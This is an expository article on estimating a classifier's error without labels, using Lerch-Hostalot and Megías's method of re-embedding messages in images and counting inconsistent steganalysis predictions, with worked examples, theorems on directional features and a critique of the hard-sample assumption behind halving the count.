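# Estimating a Classifier's Error Without Labels by Counting Inconsistent Predictions

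## The problem of unlabelled test data, and the case of hidden messages in images

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or scanned digits into the numbers 0 to 9. It learns from examples labelled with their true class. Its error rate is the share of inputs it puts in the wrong class. Researchers usually measure this rate by running the classifier on a test set, which contains labelled examples it did not see in training, and counting the mistakes. Label-free error estimation means estimating the same rate when the test set has no labels. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2019), in *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis*, proposed one such estimate for classifiers that look for secret messages in images. They change every test image in a known way, count the images whose predictions before and after the change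 contradict each other, and halve the count.

An estimate is needed because a classifier's error rate depends on the data it is run on. Deng and Zheng, in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, trained a digit classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It got 64.08% right on USPS, a collection of digits from American mail, and 25.46% right on SVHN, a collection of house numbers in street photographs. Random guessing among ten digits would get about 10% right.

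Deng and Zheng could report those figures because both collections have labels. People who use a classifier in practice often have none. Labelling by hand is expensive, and in some fields the true labels arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of card fraud that surfaces only with a later chargeback and loans that default months after the lending decision. In the meantime, engineers watch for changes in the incoming data, but these correlate only weakly with losses in performance. With a usable error estimate, they could decide whether to switch to a fallback system or warn the people who rely on the predictions. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) want an estimate to help them decide when to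 retrain detectors that judge whether a radar echo contains a target or only clutter. They would retrain only after a substantial drop in performance, because retraining takes computing time and can make a detector worse if the new training labels are wrong guesses.

Unlabelled data alone do not determine a classifier's error rate. If a classifier makes predictions for a thousand photographs, the predictions could all be right or all be wrong, depending on the true labels. Zang and colleagues make the same point about radar, where a detector's outputs do not determine its performance without some constraint on the new data. Every label-free estimate therefore rests on an assumption. A common one is that the classifier's confidence scores still match its accuracy, so that an average confidence of 0.9 means about 90% of predictions are correct. This assumption tends to fail when the data change,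 because the scores often stay high while accuracy falls. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías propose an estimate that instead relies on assumptions about what a known transformation does to an image and how a classifier behaves on images it cannot classify reliably.

### Hiding a message and looking for it

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking object, most often a digital image. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages. An image with no hidden message is called a cover image, and one with a hidden message is called a stego image.

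A greyscale image is a grid of whole numbers, typically from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In LSB matching, the simplest scheme relevant here, a secret key selects some of the pixels, and each carries one bit of the message in its least significant bit, which is 0 if the pixel's value is even and 1 if it is odd. About half of the selected pixels will already have the right bit, and the sender adds or subtracts 1 in the others. The embedding rate is the amount of hidden data in bits per pixel. *Subsequent embedding in targeted image steganalysis* (Megías and Lerch-Hostalot, 2022) calculates that LSB matching at a rate of 0.1 alters about 5% of the pixels. Each changes by only 1, which no viewer would notice.

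Newer algorithms are adaptive. They map where changes to the image would be hardest to detect, usually in busy texture, and concentrate the changes there. They also use codes that store more bits per changed pixel. In 1,000 images of 512 × 512 pixels, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías found that the adaptive algorithm HILL changed 22.6 million pixels, or 8.6% of the total, at 0.4 bits per pixel. LSB matching changed 27.5 million at only 0.2 bits per pixel. At 0.4 bits per pixel, an image of this size can hold a message of about 13 kilobytes, or roughly two thousand words of plain text.

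The analyst has to classify each image as cover or stego. Labelled training data are easy to make, since anyone with a stock of cover images can embed random messages in copies of them. This assumes a targeted setting, in which the analyst knows the embedding algorithm and at least roughly the embedding rate, but not the key. The analyst has no labels for the suspect images, because only the sender knows which of them contain a message.

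A detector can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a cover image that it classifies as stego, and a false negative is a stego image that it classifies as cover. With $TP$ for the stego images it recognises and $TN$ for the covers it recognises, the error rate is

$$\text{Err} = \frac{FP + FN}{FP + FN + TP + TN}.$$

This number depends on the make-up of the test set as well as on the detector. A test set is balanced if it contains as many covers as stego images, and unbalanced otherwise. Write $p$ for the share of covers, $a$ for the fraction of covers that the detector mistakes for stego, and $b$ for the fraction of stego images that it misses. Then

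$$\text{Err} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b.$$

One of the 2019 experiments shows how much $p$ can matter. The detector classified 446 of 500 covers as stego and missed only 7 of 500 stego images. Its error rate was therefore 89.2% on the covers, 1.4% on the stego images, and 45.3% on the balanced set of all 1,000. The detector labels nearly every image as stego, so its error rate is low only when nearly all the images are stego. A classifier that ignores its input has an error rate of 50% on a balanced set, so a rate near 50% indicates that a detector has stopped working.

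### Source mismatch

The detector in that example was trained on one collection of images and tested on another. Its error rate on unseen images from the training collection was 24.4%. Source mismatch (called "cover source mismatch" in the literature) means that the training and test images differ in camera, processing or origin. It makes steganalysis much less accurate because an embedded message leaves only tiny disturbances in an image's noise, and that noise depends on the sensor, the light sensitivity setting and every software step between the sensor and the saved file.

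Giboulot, Bas and colleagues measured the effect with EfficientNet, a modern neural network, in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*. Trained on photographs from a Nikon D610, the network had an error rate of 1.6% on other photographs from the same camera and 33.9% on photographs from an iPad Pro. The iPad photographs are somewhat harder in themselves, but a network trained on iPad photographs had an error rate of only 10.2%, so nearly 24 points of the error come from the mismatch. These error rates are for balanced classes, at the decision threshold that minimizes error on the test images. Finding that threshold requires labels, so an analyst in the field, who has none, could expect to do somewhat worse.

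A network's error can rise even when the camera stays the same. Giboulot and colleagues also took one set of Canon photographs and varied only the demosaicking, the step that reconstructs full pixels from the sensor's colour mosaic. A network trained on images from one demosaicking algorithm and tested on images from another had an error rate of 49.5%, compared with 1.5% when the training and test images came from the same algorithm.

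Training on a mixture of sources helps, and in the camera experiment it reduced the error on iPad photographs to 13.5%. But the mixture has to include images similar to those under test, and the analyst may not know how a stranger processes photographs. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, tried this on pictures by individual Flickr users. With matched training, the error was 1% both for a user with a Sony camera and for another with a Canon. Training on images that shared only the users' JPEG compression settings raised it to 38% for the Sony pictures and 46% for the Canon ones. With a mixture of eight representative sources, the error was still 14 points above the matched figure for Sony and 36 points above it for Canon. Their own method, which learns to imitate the unknown processing from 500 unlabelled images, reduced the excess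 to between 7 and 9 points for the Sony pictures, but only to between 24 and 27 for the Canon ones.

So the remedies work for some sources and fail for others, and without labels an analyst cannot tell directly which case applies. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) suggests that the ultimate solution may be to detect mismatch and then raise an alarm or withhold the decision. An error estimate would provide that warning, along with an estimated error rate. It could also catch failures not caused by mismatch. When Lerch-Hostalot and Megías halved the embedding rate of HILL from 0.4 to 0.2 bits per pixel, the error on matched images rose from 24.4% to 35.3%, only because the shorter messages left fainter traces.

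### The image collections, algorithms and detectors

The 2019 experiments combine three image collections with five embedding algorithms and several kinds of detector. Two of the algorithms work on JPEG files by changing the frequency coefficients, which JPEG files store for small blocks of the image instead of pixel values.

| Name | What it is |
|---|---|
| BOSS | 10,000 images from seven cameras, 512 × 512 pixels, from the contest "Break Our Steganographic System!" |
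| BOWS2 | 10,000 images of the same size, from the second "Break Our Watermarking System" contest |
| ALASKA | 50,000 images of various sizes from the Alaska contest; the experiments use a random 10,000, cropped to 512 × 512 and turned grey |
| LSB matching | Non-adaptive embedding in pixels, by steps of plus or minus 1 |
| HILL | Adaptive embedding in pixels; one high-pass and two low-pass image filters locate the areas where changes are hardest to detect |
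| UNIWARD | Adaptive embedding in pixels; it favours changes that are small relative to the fine detail already present |
| J-UNIWARD | The version of UNIWARD for JPEG files |
| UED | Embedding in JPEG files that spreads its changes evenly over coefficients of different sizes |
| Rich Models | A large hand-designed set of statistics on the noise in neighbouring pixels |
| Gabor features | A counterpart for JPEG files, computed with image filters that respond to detail at different orientations and scales |
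| Ensemble classifier | Many simple classifiers that vote; it takes Rich Models or Gabor features as its input |
| SRNet | A convolutional neural network that learns its own features directly from images |

Neural networks have since replaced the hand-designed features as the standard approach, and networks such as EfficientNet have replaced SRNet. Rich Models are still used as a benchmark. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (Mallet, 2026) reports more than 99% accuracy using Rich Models against schemes that hide one whole image inside another, a much larger payload than any in the table.

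### From artificial training sets to an error estimate

The error estimate grew out of an attempt to do without a training set. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2016), in *Unsupervised Steganalysis Based on Artificial Training Sets*, start from the unlabelled test set A and embed a random message in every image to make a set B. The covers in A become stego images in B, and the stego images in A become double-stego images, with a second message embedded over the first. Embedding again gives a set C of double-stego and triple-stego images. The analyst trains a classifier to tell A from C, which needs no outside labels because the analyst made C, and applies it to B. Stego images in B resemble the stego images in A, while double-stego images in B resemble those in C. Since each image in B was made from a known image in A, the classifier's predictions on B can be used to classify the images in A. If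 the classifier assigns an image in B to A, the original is classified as a cover, and if it assigns the image to C, the original is classified as stego.

This method builds its training data from the suspect images themselves, so the training and test images cannot come from mismatched sources. The analyst must still know the embedding algorithm and the approximate embedding rate, and must have a large enough test set. The argument also holds only if A contains both cover and stego images. If A contained only covers, B would contain only stego images, which would have no counterpart in A or C.

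The method in the 2019 paper uses an ordinary training set again, which risks mismatch, but keeps the extra embedding as a check on the classifier. A primary classifier sorts images into cover and stego. A secondary classifier, trained on images with one further message embedded in each, sorts them into stego and double-stego. Contradictions between the two are used to estimate the classification error. Three years later, Megías and Lerch-Hostalot gave a theoretical explanation of why a second embedding should be detectable, which is that it shifts many of an image's measured features further in the same direction as the first. In *Real-world actor-based image steganalysis via classifier inconsistency detection*, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías (2023) used the contradictions to help judge everything one person posts as a whole, instead of single images.

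The word "filter" has two meanings in this literature. In HILL and the Gabor features, filters are image-processing operations that blur a picture or bring out its detail. In the 2019 error estimate, they are consistency filters, logical rules that the outputs of the two classifiers must satisfy, and they do not alter the images. Re-embedding does alter them, by hiding a further random message in every image, whatever its class. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías call this "subsequent embedding".

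## What counts as an inconsistent prediction

The error estimate counts images whose predictions contradict each other. To find these contradictions, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías compare the predictions for an image with those for its re-embedded version.

### The procedure

The analyst starts with labelled training images, unlabelled test images, and a program that runs the suspected embedding algorithm at the suspected rate. There are four steps:

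1. Train the primary classifier on covers and stego images. This is the ordinary detector, whose error rate the analyst wants to know.
2. Re-embed every training image with a new random message and a new random key, keeping the algorithm and the embedding rate the same. Train the secondary classifier to separate the resulting stego images from the resulting double-stego images.
3. Re-embed every test image in the same way, and record which original each re-embedded image came from.
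4. Run both classifiers on both versions of every test image. This gives four outputs per image.

The check leaves the primary classifier unchanged. It requires one extra round of training and three extra classifications per test image. In most of the 2019 experiments, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías trained on 9,500 images and tested on 1,000 or fewer. The second message will probably destroy the first, but the analyst is not trying to read either.

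Neither the test images nor their re-embedded versions have labels. But re-embedding moves every image up by exactly one class, so a prediction about the re-embedded version is also a prediction about the original. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías used this link in 2016 to classify the originals. Here, it lets the analyst compare two predictions about the same original.

### The two consistency filters

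Megías and Lerch-Hostalot call their two rules the Type 1 and Type 2 consistency filters.

The Type 1 filter compares the primary classifier's label for the original with the secondary classifier's label for the re-embedded version. The two labels are consistent if they are "cover" and "stego", or "stego" and "double-stego", respectively. Since each classifier has only two possible labels, exactly one prediction is wrong when the labels are inconsistent, but the filter cannot identify which one. When they are consistent, both predictions are right or both are wrong.

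The Type 2 filter checks the remaining two outputs against facts that hold for every image, whatever its class. Assuming the sender embedded only once, no original test image is double-stego, so the secondary classifier should never label an original "double-stego". The primary classifier should never label a re-embedded image "cover", because a re-embedded image is never a cover. A prediction that breaks either rule is certainly a mistake, but not about whether the original holds a message, which is what the analyst wants to know.

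The Type 2 filter runs each classifier on a class that was missing from its training data. The secondary classifier has no label for covers, so it can only label them "stego" or "double-stego". The filter accepts "stego", which is the class nearer to cover. Likewise, the primary classifier has no label for double-stego images, and the filter accepts "stego" for them.

A flagged image is one whose outputs break at least one filter. Four outputs with two possible values each make 16 patterns:

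| Secondary on original, primary on re-embedded | Primary "cover", secondary on re-embedded "stego" | Primary "stego", secondary on re-embedded "double-stego" | Primary "cover", secondary on re-embedded "double-stego" | Primary "stego", secondary on re-embedded "stego" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stego", "stego" | **Consistent: cover** | **Consistent: stego** | Breaks Type 1 | Breaks Type 1 |
| "stego", "cover" | Breaks Type 2 | Breaks Type 2 | Breaks both | Breaks both |
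| "double-stego", "stego" | Breaks Type 2 | Breaks Type 2 | Breaks both | Breaks both |
| "double-stego", "cover" | Breaks Type 2 | Breaks Type 2 | Breaks both | Breaks both |

The filters are strict because only two of the 16 patterns are consistent. If the four outputs were independent coin tosses, the filters would flag seven images in eight. If each classifier always gave the same label, whatever it was, they would flag every image. A primary classifier that always outputs "cover" fails the Type 2 filter on every re-embedded image. If it always outputs "stego", consistency requires the secondary classifier to output "stego" for the original and "double-stego" for the re-embedded version, which it cannot do if its label never changes.

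The mismatched detector in the previous section comes close to that last case, since it labelled 939 of the 1,000 test images "stego". The outcome for nearly all of them therefore depended on whether the secondary classifier detected the extra message. The filters flagged 873 of the 1,000 images.

### Two images followed through

Lerch-Hostalot and Megías sketched the idea in 2023 with a single measured feature, whose values are low for covers, higher for stego images and higher still for double-stego images. In an invented example, covers in the training collection have values near 10, stego images near 14 and double-stego images near 18. The primary classifier's boundary is then at 12, and the secondary classifier's is at 16.

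For example, a test image is a cover with a value of 10. The primary classifier labels it "cover" because 10 is below 12. Re-embedding raises the value to 14, and the secondary classifier labels the new version "stego" because 14 is below 16. These two labels are consistent, so the image passes the Type 1 filter. The secondary classifier also labels the original "stego", because 10 is below 16, and the primary classifier labels the re-embedded version "stego", because 14 is above 12. Both labels satisfy the Type 2 filter, so the prediction counts as consistent and the image keeps its label of "cover".

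Now take a cover from a noisier camera, whose noise alone gives it a value of 17. The primary classifier wrongly labels it "stego". Re-embedding raises the value to 21, and the secondary classifier labels the new version "double-stego". These two labels match, so the Type 1 filter finds nothing wrong. But the secondary classifier also labels the original "double-stego", because 17 is above 16, and no original can be double-stego. The image breaks the Type 2 filter, which flags it. (Had the noise raised the value only to 13, all four outputs would have fitted a stego image, and the error would have gone unflagged.)

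In this example, the Type 1 filter can't flag any image. Each message adds exactly 4 and the two boundaries are exactly 4 apart, so any image below the first boundary before re-embedding is below the second afterwards. But real messages move images by unequal amounts, and real classifiers combine thousands of features. Suppose a stego image has a value of 11 and re-embedding moves it to 17. The primary classifier labels the original "cover" and the secondary classifier labels the new version "double-stego", so the Type 1 filter flags the image.

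The filters can flag an image even when the primary classifier labeled it correctly. For example, they flag a correctly labeled cover if the secondary classifier errs on the re-embedded version.

### What the classifiers must be able to separate

The filters are useful only if the classifiers can separate cover from stego, stego from double-stego, and cover from double-stego. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías list these as the conditions for the method. In 2016 they gave a more general version, meant to apply outside steganalysis too. It defines a "splitting function" as a transformation that moves every input from one class to the next. No untransformed input may coincide with an input that has been transformed once, twice or three times. The 2016 method needed the condition for three transformations because it also used triple-stego images.

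These conditions are idealised. Every cover already contains some random-looking "message" that some key would extract. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot ignore this because the chance that an untouched image already contains the message a sender wants to transmit falls exponentially with the message's length. For very short messages, the sets of untouched and message-carrying images do overlap, and no detector could work. A more practical limitation is that a classifier may be unable to distinguish two sets of images even when they have no members in common. Whether it can learn the difference depends on how much the transformation changes the measured features.

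Separating covers from stego images is the ordinary task of steganalysis. The other two pairs need an argument.

### Stego against double-stego

Both classes consist of images with hidden data in them, so it is not obvious that a classifier could separate them. The second message might also be expected to undo some of the first. It does undo some of it, but it adds more than it removes. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías counted the altered pixels in 1,000 BOSS images, comparing each image with its original cover:

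| Algorithm and bits per pixel | Pixels off by 1 after one message | Pixels off by 1 after two messages | Pixels off by 2 after two messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILL, 0.4 | 22.6 million | 34.0 million | 2.8 million |
| HILL, 0.2 | 9.9 million | 16.1 million | 0.9 million |
| UNIWARD, 0.4 | 19.5 million | 32.7 million | 1.6 million |
| UNIWARD, 0.2 | 8.5 million | 15.1 million | 0.5 million |
| LSB matching, 0.2 | 27.5 million | 49.3 million | 1.4 million |

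When the second message changes a pixel that the first had already changed, it moves the pixel further from its original value about half the time and restores it the other half. So a double-stego image has many more altered pixels than a stego image, though fewer than twice as many. It also has some pixels that are off by 2, which a single message never produces.

A larger share of altered pixels are off by 2 with HILL (about 8% at 0.4 bits per pixel) than with LSB matching (about 3%). HILL tends to alter pixels in busy texture, which is in nearly the same places in a stego image as in its cover, so the second message tends to alter the same pixels as the first.

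To find out which of the two traces matters more, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías trained a secondary classifier on BOSS images with HILL at 0.4 bits per pixel. Its error rate was 27.7%, not much worse than the primary classifier's 24.4% on the same collection. When they replaced every change of 2 with a change of 1 and trained again, the error rose to 31.6%. The changes of 2 help, but the classifier keeps most of its advantage over guessing without them, so that advantage must come mainly from the larger number of altered pixels.

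The secondary task can be noticeably harder than the primary one. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot trained a pair of EfficientNet networks on 73,000 images, using HILL and UNIWARD at five embedding rates each. On 1,000 test images, the primary network was right 90.0% of the time and the secondary network 80.7%. This may be partly because double-stego images are more varied. In this experiment, a stego image can come from any of ten combinations of algorithm and rate, and a double-stego image from any of 100 ordered pairs of those combinations. A weaker secondary classifier produces extra flags unrelated to the primary classifier's errors.

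### LSB replacement, where the check fails

The procedure fails completely on LSB replacement, an old embedding algorithm that overwrites a pixel's least significant bit with a message bit. If the bit has to change, an even value goes up by 1 and an odd value goes down by 1. A pixel with the value 100 can become 101, and a second message can turn it back into 100, but no number of messages can make it 99 or 102. When LSB matching has to change the bit, it adds or subtracts 1 at random.

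At a rate of 1 bit per pixel, LSB replacement overwrites the last bit of every pixel. Embedding a second random message overwrites them all again, so the new image, like the stego image, has the original higher bits and random last bits. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot note that the two classes are then indistinguishable. At lower rates, the second message would reach some pixels that the first had missed, so some difference would remain.

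A secondary classifier for this algorithm would do no better than chance. Suppose the primary classifier made no mistakes on a balanced test set. The secondary classifier's output for a re-embedded image would be unrelated to the class of the original, so on average half of the images would break the Type 1 filter, and the Type 2 filter could only add to that proportion. Halving it would give an estimated error of at least 25%, although the primary classifier's true error is zero.

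Such a detector is plausible, because specialised methods can easily detect LSB replacement by exploiting the asymmetry between even and odd pixels. Modern steganographic algorithms avoid LSB replacement for this reason, so the counterexample matters little to steganalysts. But it does show that the method needs both a good primary classifier and a transformation that leaves a new trace when the analyst applies it to an image that has already undergone it.

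### Cover against double-stego

The remaining pair, covers and double-stego images, is the hardest to justify because the secondary classifier is trained without covers and the primary classifier without double-stego images. The Type 2 filter still relies on the primary classifier not to classify a double-stego image as a cover. This would fail if the second message moved an image's features back towards their cover values. Double-stego images would then resemble covers, and the filters would flag images whose predictions were correct.

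Megías and Lerch-Hostalot describe the favourable case with the notion of a directional feature. A feature is any number that the classifier computes from an image. It is directional if the second embedding moves it the same way as the first. Write $X$ for the cover, $X'$ for the stego image and $X''$ for the double-stego image. A feature $f$ is directional for that image if

$$\bigl(f(X') - f(X)\bigr)\,\bigl(f(X'') - f(X')\bigr) > 0.$$

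The product is positive when both changes are increases or both are decreases. A weaker version of the condition requires only that the two changes, each averaged over random messages and keys, have the same sign.

Not all features have to be directional. If one feature keeps rising while another rises and then falls back, a linear classifier can still separate the three classes using the first feature. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot assume, as a working hypothesis, that it is sufficient for some features to be directional for most images. They do not claim that such features are necessary, since a non-linear classifier might find a more complicated pattern.

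### Why a second message pushes the same way

The paper analyses a deliberately simple set of features to show that directional features exist. Each pixel's residual is its true value minus a prediction made from its left-hand neighbour. Neighbouring pixels in a natural image are usually similar, so most residuals are close to 0. The count $h(k)$ is the number of residuals equal to the whole number $k$. These counts form a histogram with a sharp peak around 0 and long tails on both sides, and each count, or bin, serves as one feature.

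Let $a$ be the share of pixels that the embedding algorithm selects. Only about half of those need to change, so a given pixel changes with probability $a/2$. A residual involves two pixels, and it shifts by 1 if exactly one of them changes. For small $a$ the probability of this is about $a$, with upward and downward shifts equally likely. So bin $k$ loses a share $a$ of its contents and receives a share $a/2$ of the contents of each neighbouring bin. The expected count after embedding is

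$$E[h'(k)] \approx (1-a)\,h(k) + \frac{a}{2}\bigl(h(k-1) + h(k+1)\bigr).$$

The approximation leaves out cases where both pixels change. These cases have probability only $a^2/4$, and their effects on a smooth histogram largely cancel.

The formula shows that embedding smooths the histogram, because the height of each bin is expected to move towards the average of its two neighbours. The expected change is proportional to $a$, so doubling the embedding rate roughly doubles it.

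Suppose five neighbouring bins contain 60, 80, 100, 80 and 60 residuals, and the algorithm selects a fifth of the pixels, so $a = 0.2$. The expected count in the central bin after one message is

$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.1 \times (80 + 80) = 96.$$

(Including the ignored cases would make it 96.2.) The bins on either side stay at 80, because each is exactly halfway between its own neighbours: $0.8 \times 80 + 0.1 \times (60 + 100) = 80$. After a second message the expected count in the central bin is

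$$0.8 \times 96 + 0.1 \times (80 + 80) = 92.8.$$

It falls by 4 and then by another 3.2. The second change is slightly smaller because the first has already flattened the peak, but both have the same sign, so the feature is directional.

Theorem 2 of the 2022 paper gives conditions under which the second message is expected to lower a bin. The algorithm must select at most half of the pixels, so $a \le 1/2$, and the bin must satisfy both

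$$h(k) > \frac{h(k-1)+h(k+1)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad h(k) > \frac{h(k-2)+h(k+2)}{2}.$$

The first message also lowers the bin exactly when the first inequality holds, so the two conditions together make it directional in expectation. If both inequalities are reversed, the bin is expected to grow both times.

The proof applies the formula twice. The second change is negative exactly when $h(k)$ exceeds a weighted average of the two right-hand sides, with weights $(2-4a)/(2-3a)$ and $a/(2-3a)$. These weights add up to 1, and neither is negative when $a \le 1/2$, so $h(k)$ exceeds the average whenever it exceeds both right-hand sides. In the example, 100 exceeds both 80 and 60, so the theorem applies. The limit on $a$ is easy to meet in practice. HILL at 0.4 bits per pixel, for example, selects only about 17% of the pixels.

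The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem does not cover every bin. In a typical image, the few bins at the peak are higher than the averages of their neighbours and should shrink twice. The bins in the tails, where the histogram flattens out, are lower than the averages of their neighbours and should grow twice. Between the peak and the tails, where the curve changes from concave to convex, the sign of the second change is uncertain.

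The derivation assumes that pixels change independently. This is true of LSB matching but not of adaptive algorithms such as HILL, whose changes cluster together. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot derive the same approximate formula for clustered changes, but it is less accurate for them because both pixels of a residual change together more often, which makes the ignored cases more common.

### How often real features are directional

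Megías and Lerch-Hostalot first checked the formula on Lena, a standard test photograph. They ran LSB matching 1,000 times with different keys, selecting a quarter of the pixels, and averaged the changes in each bin. The averages were very close to the predictions, and nearly all bins changed in the same direction twice.

They then looked at the 21 central bins, for residuals from -10 to 10, in each of the 10,000 BOSS images. On average 15.59 of the 21 bins moved in the same direction both times. If the direction of the second change were random, the average would be 10.5.

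Actual detectors use richer features than this histogram, so the same test on Rich Models matters more. These have 34,671 features. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot chose embedding rates at which LSB matching and HILL select about the same share of pixels, and counted the features that were directional for many of the 10,000 images:

| Algorithm and bits per pixel | Features directional for more than half of the images | Features directional for more than 70% of the images |
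|---|---|---|
| LSB matching, 0.17 | 24,894 (72%) | 18,759 (54%) |
| HILL, 0.4 | 23,181 (67%) | 8,099 (23%) |

If features moved at random, roughly half of them would still be directional for more than half of the images, so the figures for that threshold are weaker evidence than they seem. The 70% threshold is more informative because, with 10,000 images, a randomly moving feature would almost never reach it. More than half of the features reach it for LSB matching, but fewer than a quarter do for HILL. Directionality is therefore clearly weaker for HILL, the adaptive algorithm, although the 8,099 features that reach 70% are still plenty for a classifier.

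Unlike the simple histogram, Rich Models include some features that use the smallest or largest of several residuals, taken in different directions from the same pixel. They also cap residuals at a maximum size, so all larger values fall into one end bin. Megías and Lerch-Hostalot prove that the approximate formula still holds for the smallest and largest residuals. In a test on 1,000 BOSS images with HILL, 18 such features were directional for 73.4% of the images on average. The four end bins were directional most often, for between 845 and 922 of the images. Pooling many rare values into one bin makes its count more stable, so chance has less effect on the direction of its change.

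None of this yet shows that the filters depend on directional features. To test that, Megías and Lerch-Hostalot took 500 covers and 500 stego images made with HILL, and erased some of the features of each image by setting them to zero:

| Features kept | Error rate of the primary classifier | Re-embedded images it labelled "cover" | Flagged images out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only directional | 30.7% | 28.6% | 585 |
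| All but a random selection | 37.4% | 31.8% | 713 |
| All but half of the directional | 36.8% | 32.6% | 729 |
| Only non-directional | 43.3% | 49.8% | 932 |

With only non-directional features, the primary classifier labelled half of the re-embedded images "cover", although none of them was. It could no longer distinguish covers from images with two messages in them, as the hypothesis predicts. But it was also bad at its ordinary task of telling covers from stego images, and a bad classifier should produce many flags anyway. Erasing the same number of features at random, as a control, reduced its performance on both tasks much less. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations for the flags, because the same features seem to help with both tasks.

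All of these checks concern hand-designed features. A neural network learns its own features, and Megías and Lerch-Hostalot left measuring how many of them are directional to future research. They see no reason to expect a network's features to behave differently, and point out that the filters had already worked with SRNet in 2019. For the networks that steganalysts now use, the evidence that features are directional is therefore indirect, and comes from how well the error estimate performs.

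## Hard samples and the factor of one half

The half-count estimate is the number of flagged images divided by twice the number of test images. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías justify dividing by two by arguing that a classifier guesses on images it cannot handle. A guess between two classes is right half the time, so there should be about as many correct guesses as wrong ones. A detector with an error rate of 24% is therefore probably guessing on about 48% of the images. These are also the images most likely to produce contradictory predictions, so there should be about two flagged images for every error.

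A hard sample is an input that the classifier cannot place reliably. Lerch-Hostalot and Megías have in mind images that the classifier's model or its training set represents poorly, such as photographs from an unfamiliar camera. Their argument gives the half-count estimate exactly if five premises hold:

- The primary classifier labels hard samples by chance.
- Half of those labels turn out to be right.
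- The filters flag every hard sample.
- The filters flag no other images.
- The primary classifier labels all other images correctly.

Suppose that $H$ of the $N$ test images are hard. All the errors are then on hard samples, and there are $H/2$ of them. The number of flagged images, $F$, equals $H$, so

$$\text{Err} = \frac{H}{2N} = \frac{F}{2N}.$$

The analyst cannot observe $H$ but can count $F$. Since $F$ is never larger than $N$, the estimate is never above 50%.

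In 2019, Lerch-Hostalot and Megías described all this only as a tendency, writing that hard samples are more likely to be flagged. In 2022, they made two of the premises explicit assumptions. The first is that the primary classifier's labels for flagged images are equivalent to random guesses, because the four outputs for such an image are inconsistent. The second is that no unflagged images are misclassified.

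They knew this second assumption was an idealisation. The 2019 paper points out that the filters can miss an image if both classifiers get its class wrong, which leaves an unflagged error. The cover in the previous section whose noise raised its value only to 13 is an example.

### What makes a sample hard

*Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (Pukowski and Lu, 2024) lists several of the many ways researchers use the term "hard sample". For support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, hard samples are those close to the decision boundary. In active learning, where a program chooses which samples people should label next, they are samples that are both uncertain and representative of the data. In hard negative mining, they are inputs that a classifier wrongly labels as positive. Other researchers use the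 term for anomalies, or for inputs altered to fool a classifier.

These definitions pick out different samples. Pukowski and Lu compared three ways of finding hard samples. The first selects the samples on which a neural network is least confident, and the second uses an "energy" score, which also measures the network's uncertainty. The third selects "stragglers", the samples the network still misclassifies at the point in training when its internal representation of a class stops contracting and begins to expand. The sets chosen by confidence and energy overlapped by 87%, but each overlapped with the stragglers by less than 50%.

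Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, likewise note that no precise measure of hardness exists. They therefore made their own hard samples, in five grades, by altering ordinary image collections. They did this in three ways, which correspond to three reasons why a sample can be hard:

- The training data contain too few samples like it.
- It differs from the other members of its class.
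- It lies close to the decision boundary.

They also separate hard samples from mislabelled ones. A network tends to learn both kinds late and with low confidence, but hard samples have correct labels.

Whether the classifier's result on a hard sample resembles a guess depends on why the sample is hard. If the sample lies near the decision boundary, a little noise can push it to either side, so the result may well resemble a guess. But a sample unlike anything in the training data can lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, and the classifier will then get it wrong consistently. This was true of the noisier cover in the previous section, with a value of 17, because no small disturbance would have changed its label from "stego" to "cover". Source mismatch produces this second kind of difficulty, so the assumption of guessing is least secure when analysts most need the estimate.

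Pukowski and Lu's results do not support a general rule that classifiers perform at chance on hard samples. On MNIST, their networks were right about 18–28% of the stragglers and 97–98% of the other digits. Guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy on stragglers is low partly because the selection starts from samples that a network got wrong. Pukowski and Lu also cite earlier work in which different models largely agreed on which samples were stragglers. Such shared difficulties would weaken the consistency filters, which miss an error if the secondary classifier makes the matching mistake.

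Hard samples are also unevenly spread over classes. In three collections, of digits, clothing and Japanese characters, Pukowski and Lu found a correlation above 0.9 between a class's error rate and its number of hard samples, with all three methods of finding them. In steganalysis, covers might be harder than stego images, or the reverse. If a detector labels most hard samples "stego", the proportion of hard samples it gets right depends on how many are stego images, which is one reason the class shares matter.

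### Other rates of guessing and flagging

The premises can be relaxed to show where the factor of one half comes from. Suppose the primary classifier gets a hard sample wrong with probability $g$, and the filters flag it with probability $d$. Keep the assumption that all errors and all flags fall on hard samples. On average there are then $gH$ errors and $dH$ flagged images, so

$$\text{Err} = \frac{g}{d}\cdot\frac{F}{N}.$$

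The factor is one half whenever $d$ is twice $g$. The original premises set $g = 1/2$ and $d = 1$, but $g = 0.4$ and $d = 0.8$ give the same factor.

If all four outputs for a hard sample are independent coin flips, the correct factor is $4/7$ rather than one half. The primary classifier is wrong half the time, so $g = 1/2$, and the filters flag seven in eight such samples, as calculated earlier, so $d = 7/8$. Dividing the flagged count by two therefore gives an estimate that is too low. With 800 hard samples in a test set of 1,000, there would be about 400 errors and 700 flagged images, and the half-count estimate would be 35% instead of 40%. About 50 of the errors would be among the 100 hard samples that the filters did not flag.

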